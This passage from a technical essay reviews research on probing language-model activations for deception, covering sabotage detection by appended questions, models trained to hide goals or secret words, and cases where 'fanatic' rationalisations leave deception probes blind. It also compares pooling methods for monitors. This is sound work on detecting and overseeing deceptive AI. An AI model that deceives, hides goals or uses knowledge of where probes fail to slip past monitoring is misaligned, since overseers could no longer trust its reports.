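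A separate probe was trained for each kind of instruction. When a model always obeys the instruction to deceive, its answer is the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other. These probes therefore can't show whether a cell holds the truth, the planned answer or both.

Using equal numbers of prompts that call for honesty and for deception would separate the two. An obedient model's answer would then depend on whether the truth and the instruction match, which is the XOR arrangement. A layer-by-layer decomposition could track how the two separate pieces become a single readable answer. The last position seems to hold that answer by the middle layers, but the existing evidence doesn't show where the model combines the pieces, because the instruction comes first in these prompts and the statement's positions can already attend to it.

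### Deception across a conversation

Deception is harder to locate because the evidence may include a goal stated early, an action taken later and a false report at the end. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) searched every position. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a short text from which a second model can reconstruct the activation. The researchers generated 4.7 million of these texts from one layer in each of four models, and another model judged whether each text was about the relevant threat.

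They then tested how well an auditor could do by reading only 5% of positions, chosen from the structure of the chat. On two datasets of prompt injection and one of concealed words, the auditor kept at least 95.8% of the success rate achieved by reading every position. On Liars' Bench, a set of honest and lying conversations, the auditor kept only 81.3%. The researchers attribute this lower figure to evidence being spread over the whole conversation.

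The rarity of relevant positions may explain part of this. On Liars' Bench, only 1.0% of positions in one model and 2.3% in the other gave a relevant text, which is two to five positions in a 200-token conversation, so a small sample can miss them. These positions were also eight to nine times as common inside the reply under examination as outside it.

The template tokens just before the reply ranked below the rest of the input on Liars' Bench, but above it in most models on the other three datasets. The ranking uses a score based on the model's computations, not on the texts themselves. On new Liars' Bench conversations, the score's average AUROC within a conversation was only 0.541, so it is weak evidence about where lies are readable.

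The clearest sign of copies comes from models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. On prompts that never mention the word, the right word appeared in the texts at 12% to 25% of the positions where the prompt was identical across models, while another model's secret word appeared at no more than 2.8%. The secret can therefore be read from any one of many positions, so a monitor would have many to choose from. This result may not carry over to lies, though, because a concealed word is a much simpler target.

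### One position after the fact

Another approach is to add a position where the model can gather the evidence. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" after each of an agent's actions. They filled in the answer "No." and probed the activations, then subtracted the score for the answer "Yes." to remove the context's contribution to both scores. They aimed to detect statements the model believes to be false, which is a narrower target than deception.

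The simpler probes read one token at six layers and average the results. The larger probes combine many tokens and layers, and one is a small transformer that attends across both. The strongest probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of agent tasks and 0.980 on another, slightly above the best monitors that read only the agent's visible actions (0.977 and 0.976).

Even the larger probes read only the positions of the appended question and answer, not those where the agent acted. The results show that later positions can gather enough information to identify sabotage, but not whether that information was held at one earlier position, held at many, or recoverable only from several positions together. The question may also prompt the model to work out something that no earlier cell contained in usable form.

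In one experiment, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal. One was lying, because training had given it that goal, and the other was telling the truth. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but the transformer probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. This rules out the visible text as the source of the information, which comes from the models' weights and can be read from their activations.

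Other probes detect deception using the activations of a second model that reads the transcript. *AgentDecept* (2026) replays conversations from Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash and probes layer 27. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.979 for false statements, but it caught only 56.8% of deceptive runs at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. Because it uses GLM's activations, it can't show where information about the deception is held in Gemini.

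The signal at a late position also depends on the preceding text. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes a probe at the "Answer:" marker between a model's written reasoning and its reply. A model trained into what the paper calls fanaticism wrote rationalisations that left no signal of conflict at that marker. Replaying the same tokens gave identical scores at every layer, but rationalisations with a similar meaning from another source did not hide the signal. The same position can therefore be informative for some deceptive models but not others.

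The evidence for deception doesn't favour a single arrangement. A decomposition would need cells from the original action, the later false statement and the appended question, all with the same lie as the target. If the question's cell made the earlier ones unnecessary, they would have no unique information about the lie. Synergy between the action and the statement would require a monitor to read both.

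A deception probe's training data may matter more than the token position it reads. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* compares 2,000 deception probes and finds that the system prompt used to create the training examples explains 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the layer or how tokens are combined.

### Pooling scores over positions

If a linear probe gives position $i$ the score $s_i = w\cdot x_i$, three common ways of pooling the scores of $n$ positions are

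$$\text{mean: } \frac1n\sum_i s_i, \qquad \text{maximum: } \max_i s_i, \qquad \text{attention: } \sum_i a_i s_i, \quad a_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot x_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot x_j}}.$$

The vector $q$ is learned along with $w$ and determines which positions get the most weight. These weights belong to the probe, not to the model's attention heads.

The best method depends on how the signal is distributed across positions. Suppose a conversation has four positions, each with a score that contains independent, normally distributed noise. In one case, deceptive conversations score one standard deviation of the noise higher at all four positions. In the others, they score two standard deviations higher at a single position and no higher at the rest. The table gives the resulting AUROCs, assuming attention uses ideal weights.

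| Where the signal is | Last token | Mean | Maximum | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally at all four positions | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Only at the last | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Only at one earlier position | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Bajwa and Poesio compared last-token, mean and attention pooling in probes of Llama-3.1-8B for deception at layer 12, high-stakes situations at layer 20 and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) at layer 19. On conversations unlike the training data, mean pooling was best for high stakes, with an AUROC of 0.774 against 0.687 for the better last-token probe. For sycophancy, a last-token probe was best, at 0.879, and the mean-pooled probes did worst. The sycophantic and candid replies shared a template and differed mainly in the final word, so averaging diluted the difference. In one example, attention pooling put 38% of its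 weight on the token that gave the answer.

For deception, logistic regression scored 0.722 with the mean and 0.571 with the last token, but a simpler probe, based on the difference between the two class averages, reached 0.696 from the last token alone. Much of the apparent gain from pooling may therefore reflect how badly logistic regression generalised, rather than information being spread across tokens. The design may also favour the mean, because the researchers chose each layer by the performance of a mean-pooled probe. They also excluded template tokens, so the "last" token was never the end-of-prompt position that Zhao and colleagues studied.

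Moving from one position to all of them can add at most the unique information of the other positions ($U$) plus their synergy with the first ($S$). A real gain shows that the single position did not hold all the usable information, but not which of the two parts was missing. Noisy copies produce a gain because their errors average out, and positions that hold different parts of the evidence also produce one. Even the mean can recover a decision that is masked at one position by a large unrelated number, as in the earlier subtraction example, provided the two positions store that number along different directions.

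A lack of gain from pooling doesn't rule out synergy either. In the access-code example, none of these pooling methods can identify every match before attention has combined the digits. With mean or attention pooling, whether the score passes a threshold depends on a sum of one term per position, and no such sum separates matches from mismatches. Max pooling fails too, because any digit that pushes the score past the threshold in a match also does so in some mismatch.

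To find the source of a gain from pooling positions, a researcher can reuse the earlier check on synergy estimates, swapping one position's vectors between examples with the same label. If the gain remains, it comes from separate contributions, such as noisy copies or different pieces of evidence. If it disappears, the gain depended on information that the positions encode jointly.
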